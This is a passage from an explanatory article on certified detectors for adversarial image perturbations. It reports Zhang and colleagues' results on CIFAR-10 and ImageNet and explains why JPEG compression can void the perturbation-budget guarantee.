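For most trained networks, any value of L that researchers can prove is too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate a local value from the uploaded image and a slightly altered copy. The guarantee holds for an attack only if this estimate is high enough, and how high it must be depends on the clean original. An evaluator who has the original can check this, but an operator who has only the upload cannot tell whether a particular decision is certified.

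On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an ε of 0.1, the two approximate detectors flagged every successful attack in the main test, with a false positive rate of about 30%. The guarantee covered about 75% of those attacks. At an ε of 0.5, the false positive rate was about 93%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that maximized the margin of the wrong label. At an ε of 0.1, both detectors still flagged every successful attack, but the certified share fell to about 9%. A more careful estimate of the local value raised that share to 98% for one detector and 77.5% for the other. On ImageNet, the joint success rate was at most 2.8%. The attack did not try to lower the local estimate, which the threshold depends on. A better attack could therefore still weaken these results, but not the SortNet guarantee.

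None of these tests transformed the images, and the guarantee does not automatically extend to compression. If a photo site screens the original upload but classifies a compressed copy, the guarantee applies to the original's label. A camouflaged image is classified correctly before compression, so the guarantee holds even if the detector does not flag it.

If the detector and the classifier both receive the compressed copy, the relevant distance is between the compressed versions of the clean and adversarial images. Compression can increase that distance. With a divisor of 16, JPEG rounds coefficients to multiples of 16, so 7.9 becomes 0 and 8.1 becomes 16, and a difference of 0.2 grows to 16. An adversarial image can therefore be within the perturbation budget when uploaded but exceed it after compression.

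Measuring the distance from the uncompressed original doesn't help either. Even without an attack, compressing a 32 × 32 colour image to 31 decibels, a level that Aydemir and colleagues used, changes it by an L2 distance of about 1.6. The certified detector already flags 95% of clean images at an ε of 1.0.
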